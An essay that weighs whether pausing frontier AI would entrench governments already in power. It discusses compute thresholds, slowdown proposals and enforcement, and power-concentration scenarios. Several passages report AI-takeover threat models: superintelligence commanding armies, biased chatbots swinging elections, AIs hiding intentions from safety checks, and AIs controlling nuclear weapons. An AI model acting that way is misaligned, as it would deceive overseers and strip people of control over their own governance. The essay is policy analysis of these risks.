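# Whether Pausing AI Would Preserve the Capabilities That Favor Governments Already in Power

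## What a pause would restrict, and the claim about governments

A capability pause is a temporary halt to building AI models more capable than existing ones, whether states agree on it or one state imposes it. Most people who propose one fear that developers will lose control of stronger systems, or that these systems will help someone carry out a devastating attack. But a pause would also affect the balance of power between governments and the people they govern, and between strong states and weak ones. Governments already use AI to watch, police and persuade people. A pause would not by itself end those uses, and some critics conclude that it would favor whoever holds power when it begins.

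If all training of stronger models stopped tomorrow, a police ministry would still have its cameras and the software that matches faces to identity photographs. It would also have programs that read number plates and transcribe phone calls, and it could run a current large language model on its own servers to sort through case files and intercepted messages. The ministry's opponents, such as an opposition party, a newspaper or the organizers of a protest, could keep using today's chatbots to research, translate and write software, either through a company's website or on their own machines. Neither side would have next year's model, and most of the dispute is about which side would lose more from that.

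Whether a pause would preserve the capabilities that favor governments already in power depends partly on who may use the strongest models when it begins. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration spent two months in the summer of 2026 restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively. Export controls made two Anthropic models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI split a new model into restricted tiers after officials raised similar concerns. A pause that began during such restrictions would hold capability at a level that much of the public could not yet use, unless the rules on access also changed.

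### Training, running and adapting a model

A developer trains a model by passing data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, again and again. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For large language models a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

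training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference means running a trained model. It takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the same model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it processes. Hardware that could carry out the training run once could instead process some 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion messages of 1,000 tokens each. In practice the figure would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently at inference. A ban on large training runs would leave those chips free to run existing models, so AI use could grow considerably during a pause, in government ministries as much as elsewhere.

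Post-training is further training that adapts a trained model to a purpose, usually with far less compute than the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A police contractor could use it to make a model better at sorting crime reports in the local language. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters, anyone with the hardware can post-train it, and nobody can recall the copies.

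All of this concerns general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. A narrow system does one kind, such as matching faces, and can do it very well with little compute. Training a face-matching system takes many thousands of times fewer operations than training the language model in the example above.

Regulators have trouble limiting capability directly, because nobody can test a model before it exists and tests of finished models miss things. Compute is easier to regulate. Developers can estimate it before training starts, very large runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. Regulators can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule bans training or requires a license, monitoring or a report. The EU's AI Act, for instance,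 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms yield the same ability from fewer operations, and developers can improve a finished model through post-training or by letting it reason for longer at inference. Compute has also never been a good proxy for power over people. A face-matching system connected to every street camera in a capital city takes far less compute to train than any threshold meant for frontier language models, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would have no reason to notice it.

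### Domestic and international advantage

People arguing about a pause often confuse two different advantages a government can have. The domestic advantage is over its own population and political opponents. Police who photograph a demonstration and compare the faces with a national identity register may be able to name many of the participants by the evening. The participants cannot identify plain-clothes officers this way because they do not have the register.

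The international advantage is the one leading states have over other states. American companies train the strongest models, and a country with no such companies and few advanced chips has to rent access or use weaker open-weight models. The effect of a pause on this gap depends on its form. A common ceiling would let the countries behind catch up as far as the ceiling, while a ban on new training runs would keep every country roughly where it was, with the leaders still ahead.

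Some advocates of a slowdown say openly that they want to keep the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a passage quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Amodei added that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states, chiefly China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

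A government can have an advantage over its own people without having one over other states, and the reverse is also possible. A small autocracy that buys its camera network abroad leads no other state in AI, yet it may have an overwhelming advantage over its own dissidents. A country could also keep a long lead over every rival while its courts and voters restrain its police. Evidence that a pause would preserve the American lead therefore does little to show whether it would help any government, including the American one, control its own people.

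### The claim in five steps

The claim that a pause would strengthen governments already in power has five parts:

1. The pause stops developers from building more capable general-purpose models.
2. It leaves alone the models that exist, narrow systems, and systems that states run themselves. This can happen by silence or through an exemption, meaning a use, user or system that a law or treaty leaves outside its limits, such as national security or policing.
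3. The systems that remain help governments more than they help the governments' opponents.
4. The capabilities that the pause stopped would have evened the balance.
5. The arrangement lasts long enough for the difference to matter.

The full claim is true only if all five parts are true. Someone who gave each part an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier parts held, would give the whole claim about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and the evidence may make some parts nearly certain. Still, a critic cannot establish the full claim just by pointing out that police would keep their cameras. That would show that governments would have an advantage during a pause, but to blame the pause, the critic also has to show that the advantage would have been smaller without one.

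The effects of a pause should be compared with those of continued development, not with the situation today. Suppose a ministry's advantage over its opponents is 5 on some scale now, and would rise to 6 during a pause as the ministry installs more of the equipment it is still allowed to buy. If continued development would have lowered the advantage to 3 by giving the opponents better tools, the pause has entrenched the ministry. If continued development would have raised it to 9, the pause has protected the opponents, even though they are worse off than when it began.

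People in the industry already disagree about whom stronger AI would help. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future in which a handful of companies and governments are in control. On that view, stronger AI helps people check the power of the state, and a pause would keep it from those who need it. One reason *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives against pausing is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That concern is about the balance of power between countries, and it assumes that stronger AI makes whichever state gets it more powerful. If the same is true within a country, continued development could widen a government's advantage over its citizens.

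The length of a pause matters almost as much. In his September essay, Amodei writes of gaining "even an extra year or two" for safety research. An opposition movement might lose little in that time, but a ban lasting a generation could determine which tools the movement ever gets to use.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2025 and 2026

The question became practical when a series of public appeals brought the idea of slowing AI into ordinary politics. The appeals ask for quite different things, and most ask for less than a capability pause.

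The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, released the most restrictive of these proposals on October 22, 2025. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, though the institute's own definition is looser and covers AI that outperforms all humans at most such tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and until it has "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no compute threshold or end date, and it doesn't say who would judge whether the two conditions are met. Models short of superintelligence could presumably keep improving under the prohibition,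 which weakens the first part of the claim about governments. The lack of an end date strengthens the last part, since the prohibition could stand for decades.

The same release gives some indication of what a pause would spare. It says supporters want "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in health, energy and education. One of them, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, also mentioned tools that "strengthen national security". His remark doesn't show that a treaty would exempt such tools, but it suggests that people who oppose superintelligence readily accept narrow systems in the hands of the state.

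In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The cited copy lists 1,171 signatories; IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, so that the world would have the option of buying time. They did not ask for a slowdown, despite some of the headlines. Nolan confirms that the statement does not call on any company to slow down now, and quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that the signatories "don't want a pause".

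The AI companies turned to the government because each is afraid to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has reason to defect. AI may be safer if all the developers slow down together, but one that slows down alone risks losing customers and influence to the others.

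The companies' leaders went further in September, though not as far as the coverage implied. In an essay published on September 12, Amodei chiefly demanded that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but he also explained that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed itself to one of the plan's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments, remained proposals.

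Within hours three rivals had endorsed the essay. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He said that OpenAI would also give access to external evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. None of these replies, as quoted, includes a limit on compute or a date for stopping anything. Access for evaluators may well make AI development safer, but it does not keep a stronger model from anyone, so it could not by itself affect governments as critics of a pause predict.

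The White House took an even milder approach. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies concluded an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the approach as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

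Senator Bernie Sanders wants something much closer to a capability pause. Berkowitz describes his campaign as a push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Under such a law, officials would have to decide which models are too advanced and enforce that decision. The companies' proposals are milder, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that they still depend on cooperation between competitors and, to an extent, on government regulation. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they prove unsafe. She also wanted Washington to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. The power to block models would let a government decide which ones its own citizens can use, and the chip restrictions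 would help it stay ahead of other states.

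## The case that a pause would entrench those in power

Critics of a pause argue that a government with the power to block AI models could choose whom to exempt, and would exempt itself while stopping companies and the public. They also argue that a temporary pause would become permanent and that only a worldwide police state could enforce it. Some fear that a society cut off from new technology would lose one of the main things that threaten its rulers' hold on power. These arguments support different steps of the claim, and the one about enforcement would apply even if the AI that a pause preserved were useless to governments.

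### Selective restraint

Officials would write, interpret and enforce the rules of a pause, and their own security services would probably be among the first to ask for exceptions. Companies and the public couldn't grant themselves exceptions. Critics therefore expect a pause to bind everyone except the institutions most able to abuse AI.

In the mild version of this argument, a pause lets governments keep the capabilities they have. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a pause at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, calling for an indefinite halt to the biggest training runs. Constantin reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026) that the halt would spare voice models and narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AI companies could also keep selling inference. These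 exemptions aren't meant to help the police, but software that transcribes a doctor's notes can also transcribe a tapped phone call, and an interior ministry could buy inference on the same terms as a hospital unless another rule forbade it.

The state's AI systems would also keep improving during a pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, pointed out that most proposals would not restrict hardware research. By Belrose's figures, the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A trained model performs better when it can reason for longer, so cheaper computation would make existing models more capable. The government's opponents would benefit from the same falling prices, so this would favor the government only if it had more use for cheap inference than they did, perhaps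 because it has millions of intercepted messages to read.

In the harsher version of the argument, governments keep training stronger models after everyone else has stopped. This version depends much less on the claim that stronger AI would even the balance of power. If the state gets the same models with or without a pause and the public loses them, the gap widens as long as the government's opponents would have found any use for them.

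A government could keep developing AI during a pause, either openly through a national security exemption or in secret. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but he counts concentrated power among the central worries about doing so. His essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) explains why secret development would be hard to prevent. The United States might confirm that China was building no new data centers, but it could hardly rule out a secret state project to improve algorithms. Carlsmith draws a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, so the Soviet Union was able to run a huge weapons program for years while party to the treaty.

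Carlsmith thinks the danger is smaller inside a single country. A national regulator can stop or approve AI development without owning any AI, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Rival states have no such neutral regulator, because inspectors who study an American project's safety case could pass its secrets to China. The lack of one pushes governments toward a single shared project, or toward one dominant country that enforces the rules on the rest, perhaps with AI-powered military superiority. The second arrangement worries Carlsmith even if the dominant country is a democracy. It would mainly increase that country's power over other countries, but whoever ran the world's only advanced AI project would also be powerful at home.

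Selective restraint strongly supports the second step of the claim, that a pause leaves alone the systems states run. It doesn't show that those systems are worth more to a government than stronger ones would have been. The harsher version of the claim also depends on the state having its own training project. A government that buys its best models from private companies would be stuck with the current ones, like everybody else, once the companies stopped developing stronger ones. Critics also tend to assume that without a pause the public would get stronger models promptly, but the American restrictions of summer 2026 make that doubtful.

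### Duration

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will adopt legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

Some past moratoriums were temporary, while others led to lasting bans. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, also ended. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground was followed by a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on editing heritable genes have no expected end.

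Barnett describes three ways AI could end up effectively banned, as cloning was. Legislators could ban it outright. They could extend a pause they had meant to be temporary, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. Building nuclear plants is still legal in the United States, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Barnett thinks this is partly because regulators can keep tightening the requirements.

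A pause could even continue by default. If the law required developers to prove a new system safe, they might fail for decades, since the main fear is of an AI that hides its intentions under close examination. Meanwhile, chips would get cheaper, so ending the pause would cause a sudden jump in capability, and the prospect of that jump would be a reason to extend the pause. People who feared for their jobs, or who just liked things as they were, could also support extending it.

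All this makes a long pause plausible but provides little evidence of how likely one is. The German case is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only the year before Fukushima. The moratorium therefore revived an old policy that already had many supporters. An AI pause would gain such supporters only if opposition to AI became as well organized as the German anti-nuclear movement.

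The more alarming part of Barnett's essay concerns enforcement. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its old level, about three and a half halvings (log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5) would undo the increase in seven to ten years.

Better algorithms would weaken the ban faster. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the leading developers stopped and a secret project continued at that rate, the project would catch up after

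catch-up time ≈ 8 months × log₂(leaders' compute ÷ secret project's compute)

A project with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need about 27 months to catch up, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, though AI that does research could speed up progress again.

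Inspectors who began with a few enormous data centers would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller ones, and eventually the researchers themselves. Barnett argues that halting algorithmic progress would take a global monitoring apparatus and police to stop people from sharing what ordinarily counts as free speech. Every country would have a strong reason to cheat. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens because being one is so profitable, and Barnett expects AI to be far more profitable. Barnett concludes that plausibly nothing short of "a global police state" could sustain a pause for more than a few decades, but calls this conclusion uncertain and doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting such a state.

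The harm might also outlast the ban. Barnett's example is eastern Germany, where decades of communist rule shaped a political culture that still differs from the west's, and people remain more likely to vote for socialist politicians. This is rather weak evidence, because former East Germans vote in free elections, and a lasting preference for certain parties is very different from a lasting police state.

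Belrose opposed a pause mostly on safety grounds, arguing that researchers would have only weak models to study, that development would move underground or to countries with looser rules, and that a sudden end to the pause could let one or a few AI systems gain immense power. Relying largely on Barnett, Belrose also thought that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely, but considered such a pause improbable. A pause in only some countries would let the others gain on them. If the countries that paused were today's leaders, this would shrink the international advantage that a pause supposedly preserves.

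Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, raised the same worry at the DealBook panel. He said that enforcing the ban Hendrycks wanted would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems too strong for the proposal as Hendrycks described it, which covers only the biggest training runs. People disagree about whether monitoring chips is a step toward mass surveillance, but it is much less intrusive than watching every programmer. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to keep anyone from building catastrophic AI for at least a few years. To be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary in itself". Hodak's description fits that kind of enforcement, and it also fits a pause that had lasted for decades.

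People who accept such surveillance usually do so to prevent a catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a state with ubiquitous surveillance doesn't need to stop pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might even create them to keep its position. On this view, worldwide surveillance would do more harm than good unless people also found new ways to constrain the state.

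The duration argument supports the last step of the claim, that the arrangement lasts. It also adds a route to entrenchment that the five steps leave out, because a worldwide police force would strengthen whichever government commanded it, whatever AI that government was allowed to keep. But Barnett assumes that governments would build the police force rather than let the pause lapse. His reasons for thinking a long ban is hard to enforce are also reasons to expect it to fail, and a ban that fails after eight years because cheap hardware has made it unenforceable does not entrench anyone for long. The danger arises if governments care enough about the ban to keep it even when doing so is politically damaging.

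### Whether development would restart

A pause might also last without enforcement, because nobody manages to restart development. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes an economic argument for this. It attributes progress in AI to Moore's law, the long-run growth in the computing power that a given sum buys, and to a rapid increase in investment. It argues that investment depends on momentum, which a pause would break, scaring off investors. So "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding and little progress, driven only by Moore's law.

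At the rate Barnett gives, Moore's law alone would cut the cost of a training run from $1 billion at the start of a pause to $100 million seven to ten years later. AI companies would also still have revenue if they could keep selling inference. It is difficult to fear both outcomes that Barnett and wolajacy describe. Barnett thinks the pressure to build AI would grow until only a police state could contain it, whereas wolajacy expects the pressure to fade so far that superintelligence may never arrive.

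In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who studies the risks of AI, thinks there is little risk that AI development would fail to restart for a very long time after a pause. Grace compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Forever is a long time, and people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace also finds it odd to want to settle the matter now, because this assumes that present society is so much more capable of acting than future society that keeping the choice in present hands justifies huge sacrifices.

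This is a good answer to wolajacy. It is less effective against Barnett, because people in countries that ban human cloning still know that cloning exists. It also assumes that future people will have a say. If a pause had made a government strong enough to ignore its population, the rulers would decide whether to restart. Many would want to, for growth or to get ahead of a rival. The rulers with the most reason to keep the ban would be those who expected stronger AI to help their opponents, and in that case the ban would entrench them.

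The people who design a pause can also plan its end. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a pause by a single company. The company stops its capability research and resumes training if others do not follow. It moves its researchers to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, so it doesn't have to fire them. Such a pause requires no police, and if it fails, development continues. Irving concedes that the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

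For international regimes, Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which make the rules expire on a set date, transparency requirements, and oversight divided among several independent bodies. A sunset clause reverses the default that worries Barnett, since those who want to prolong the ban would have to win the argument again each time. They might well win it, and exit rules in a treaty do little if the strongest parties ignore them.

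### Stagnation

Even a pause that every government obeyed without policing could favor those in power if it stopped society from changing. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. It argues that an exception for AI will grow until it covers nearly everything, even though supporters of a pause often call themselves friends of technology in every other case. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would raise economic growth at least tenfold. AI would then be behind most innovation and improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be like stopping technology altogether. wolajacy has a similar fear and calls never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk".

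These are arguments about lost prosperity. They support a conclusion about power only if new technology also tends to unseat rulers, and there is some historical evidence that it does. Printing let religious dissenters reach readers faster than the Church could silence them. Factories drew workers into cities, where they could organize, strike and eventually win the vote. In both cases people outside the ruling group gained enough power that rulers had to bargain with them or fight them. If technology stood still, the people who already held the land, the ministries and the police would face fewer such challengers.

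This argument is the broadest support for the fourth step of the claim, that what the pause stopped would have evened the balance of power. It doesn't require naming a tool the opposition would have used, because the upheaval itself would weaken those in power. But upheaval can also leave rulers stronger. Railways and telegraphs let nineteenth-century governments move troops and orders across a country in hours instead of weeks. China's economy has grown enormously since the late 1970s, through several technological revolutions, and the same party still governs.

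The comparison with electricity also exaggerates what a capability pause would do. A cap on training resembles a limit on the size of new power stations that leaves everyone free to wire their houses and invent appliances. Businesses and laboratories would keep finding uses for existing models, probably for years, so stagnation is only a minor worry if the ban lasts two or three years, though it is a serious one if the ban is indefinite. The analogy with factories also has a weakness, because factory workers gained political power when their employers and governments needed them, while the growth that the essay predicts comes from AI that replaces workers.

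## The case that continuing would concentrate power more

If AI comes to do most of the work, rulers will depend much less on the people they rule, and faster development would make this happen sooner. This is why many supporters of a pause, while accepting that governments would hold a lot of power during it, expect continued development to give far more power to whoever controls the strongest AI.

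Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he described how one to three companies could take over all the jobs while privately deciding what values their AIs have. Governments would then have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". A slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing elections undetected, and eventually robot armies commanded by a superintelligence would hold the hard power.

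Small leads could also grow into large ones. A company whose AI does AI research gets a better AI, which does the next round of research faster, so a rival a few months behind falls further back with each round. Kokotajlo thinks a country that got ahead in this way might well destroy its competitors, because otherwise they would eventually catch up. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example with economic growth. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, then after ten years the ratio between them would have risen by a factor of

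(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

Alexander thinks the United States could then easily crush its rival. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours rates both the replacement of workers and this kind of runaway lead as decently likely.

### Superintelligence in a few hands

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. To prevent that, four of its researchers propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to large training runs and the research behind them, possibly for decades. They concede that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", since a government could abuse its central control of AI infrastructure,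 monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. But they think the current course is far more dangerous.

They argue that a superintelligence that does what its owners want might give those owners unrivalled economic, military or technological power. On present trends a private company would build it, possibly with government agencies as partners and with little public oversight, so perhaps one to ten people would control it. Few mechanisms could then stop those people from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this and give societies time to build institutions that could govern superintelligence.

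Scher and colleagues don't derive the figure of one to ten people, and it probably understates how many would have to cooperate. A chief executive needs engineers and data-center staff, and a government could intervene. But employees can check their employer's power only while the employer needs them, and a superintelligence could do their jobs.

The chance that a few people end up ruling in this way is roughly

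chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance that its owners can control it × chance that they use it to rule

With illustrative figures of 80, 50 and 50 percent, this comes to 20 percent. Someone who gives the owners just a 5 percent chance of controlling it gets 2 percent, because they think the owners would most likely lose power along with everyone else. MIRI's researchers are much closer to this pessimistic view, since they say developers are not on track to solve alignment. Their argument about tyranny therefore matters most to readers who are more hopeful about alignment than the researchers are.

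Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency for the halt itself. They point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, which are fairly reassuring precedents. They also cite the government's extensive existing surveillance, including of Americans, which is a less reassuring one.

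It is also unclear who would build the new institutions. The draft suggests that world leaders might require a solution to power concentration before lifting the halt, but this condition would be optional. The council governing the agreement would start with two members, the United States and China, so leaders who benefit from concentrated power would judge whether the problem had been solved.

### Spreading similar models widely

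The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI down than stop it. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. The American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving under a limit that both countries raise together, until they pause development in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the method as slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

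Kokotajlo reasons that if AIs run the economy and the military, whoever controls the AIs controls nearly everything. The plan therefore calls for many companies in several countries to have about equally capable AI, which a slower pace and published research are meant to bring about. Without rapid feedback, the leader can't pull far ahead, and once companies publish their training methods, any company with as much compute can build a comparable model. Smaller powers would receive a share of the compute for joining.

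In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, writes that under the plan three to five countries and ten to fifteen companies would have roughly equal AI, instead of one or two countries with about three big AI companies each. The team predicts that if the plan goes ahead, about ten companies would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader by 2035.

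Several owners could still collude, and Kokotajlo worries about an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". Plan A would therefore make the training process public, so that outsiders could check what companies put into their AIs. Showing it only to the government would not be enough, because a president could secretly order that the AIs stay loyal to the president in a constitutional crisis. If full publication were politically impossible, independent auditors could inspect the companies instead, though companies or governments might corrupt the auditors.

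Kokotajlo applies similar reasoning to tools that could help either side, such as lie detectors. In the scenario, reliable ones appear in the mid-2030s and voters press politicians to take the test, but rulers could also use them to purge potential whistleblowers. Kokotajlo thinks a ban might be worse, since a secret military project could build lie detectors anyway and leave the country's leader as the only person able to use them. A capability pause that states could secretly evade would have the same problem.

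A complete halt, which the team calls Plan S, would avoid these upheavals, and Kokotajlo counts that in its favor. Alexander gives three reasons why the team still prefers to keep developing AI. An agreement that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably collapse. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its compute might build dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improved, preventing dangerous training might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", a concern close to Barnett's fear of a global police state.

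Most of the diffusion in Plan A is between companies and between states. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its compute lead over China. Most other countries would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The gap between the leading states and the rest would narrow, but the leaders would still set the rules.

Citizens would gain power over their government mainly by reading how developers train its AI and by using foreign models it doesn't control. Alexander doubts foreign models would help much, because foreign companies block American users whenever Washington tells them to, and only people with technical skills would get around the blocks.

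Plan A would also take away most people's leverage as workers. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a citizens' dividend funded by AI proceeds supports the rest. Kokotajlo hopes honest AI advisers would make voters better informed and harder to manipulate. That might make up for the lost leverage in a democracy, but it would do little for people who have no vote.

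Kokotajlo told the interviewer that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. The team claims only that Plan A would make power less concentrated than the default course would, not less concentrated than it is today. The team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

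### The costs Carlsmith accepts

Carlsmith also supports restraint but is much less sure that it would spread power. The essay's case for restraint is mainly about safety, and part of it concerns whether rivals have to race at all.

Suppose country A would have a 50 percent chance of causing extinction if it built superintelligence first, country B would have a 60 percent chance, and the eventual risk would be only 10 percent if neither rushed. If B rushes, A has a reason to rush too. If B holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and Carlsmith thinks A could easily prefer to hold back as well. Each country would then keep to the pause out of self-interest as long as it trusted the other to do the same. They would still want inspections, but they might need much less coercion than critics of a pause predict. This assumes that both governments take the risk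 seriously, since a government that doesn't would rush regardless.

Carlsmith also considers how long a pause is worthwhile, since each year of delay exposes people to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent and the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75 percent. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily achieve this for years, though maybe not for decades. The safety argument is thus strongest for the early years of a pause, when governments have had the least time to entrench themselves.

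Carlsmith thinks a slowdown could either reduce or increase the concentration of power. Unrestrained development could concentrate power in AI companies or governments, and a slowdown would give countries more time to fit AI into their checks and balances. Even a state that didn't worry about alignment might join a slowdown to keep a rival from making a bid for military supremacy. But an international regime would have to be strong enough to overcome huge commercial and geopolitical incentives. Carlsmith expects it to be more intrusive than anything states have tried, with unprecedented risks of abuse, and finds even the monitoring of compute somewhat scary.

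Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states during a pause. Carlsmith thinks they might well lose some or all of their lead, either because they regulate while autocracies don't or because autocracies use the time to catch up. At worst, an authoritarian state would achieve permanent military and economic dominance. Plan A is especially open to this objection because it would show China how American companies train their models. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to acknowledge such trade-offs, and he cautions those who want restraint for the sake of alignment not to assume that it also helps prevent concentration of power.

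### Entrenchment at the present level

These arguments make a good case that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous for liberty than a pause. But they don't show that holding AI at its present level would prevent governments from entrenching themselves. A government's advantage over its opponents could still grow during a pause, even if it would have grown much more with continued development. 80,000 Hours, summarizing Kokotajlo's views, says that even if AI were frozen at today's capabilities, it would transform society over twenty years as much as the internet did. That transformation would presumably extend to police forces.

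The one to ten people MIRI describes might also be company executives, who could overpower existing governments. A halt that stopped them would protect those governments, elected or not. Voters in a democracy could still replace their government, while the Chinese Communist Party would have one fewer threat to its rule. So continuing could concentrate power more than a pause would, even if a pause could still favor governments already in power.

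The end of Plan A raises the same difficulty. In Alexander's account, aligned AIs take control of nuclear weapons in about 2040 and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while the American president or China's paramount leader still makes day-to-day decisions. AIs that prevent coups might also protect an unelected leader from a revolution.

The best reason to prefer the entrenchment that comes with a pause is that people could probably undo it. Today's AI can help find a dissident, but police officers still make the arrest, and they can refuse. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Much of the fear of AI-enabled coups is that stronger systems would let a leader do without people who can refuse orders. A government that became more secure during a ten-year pause would still depend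 on them.

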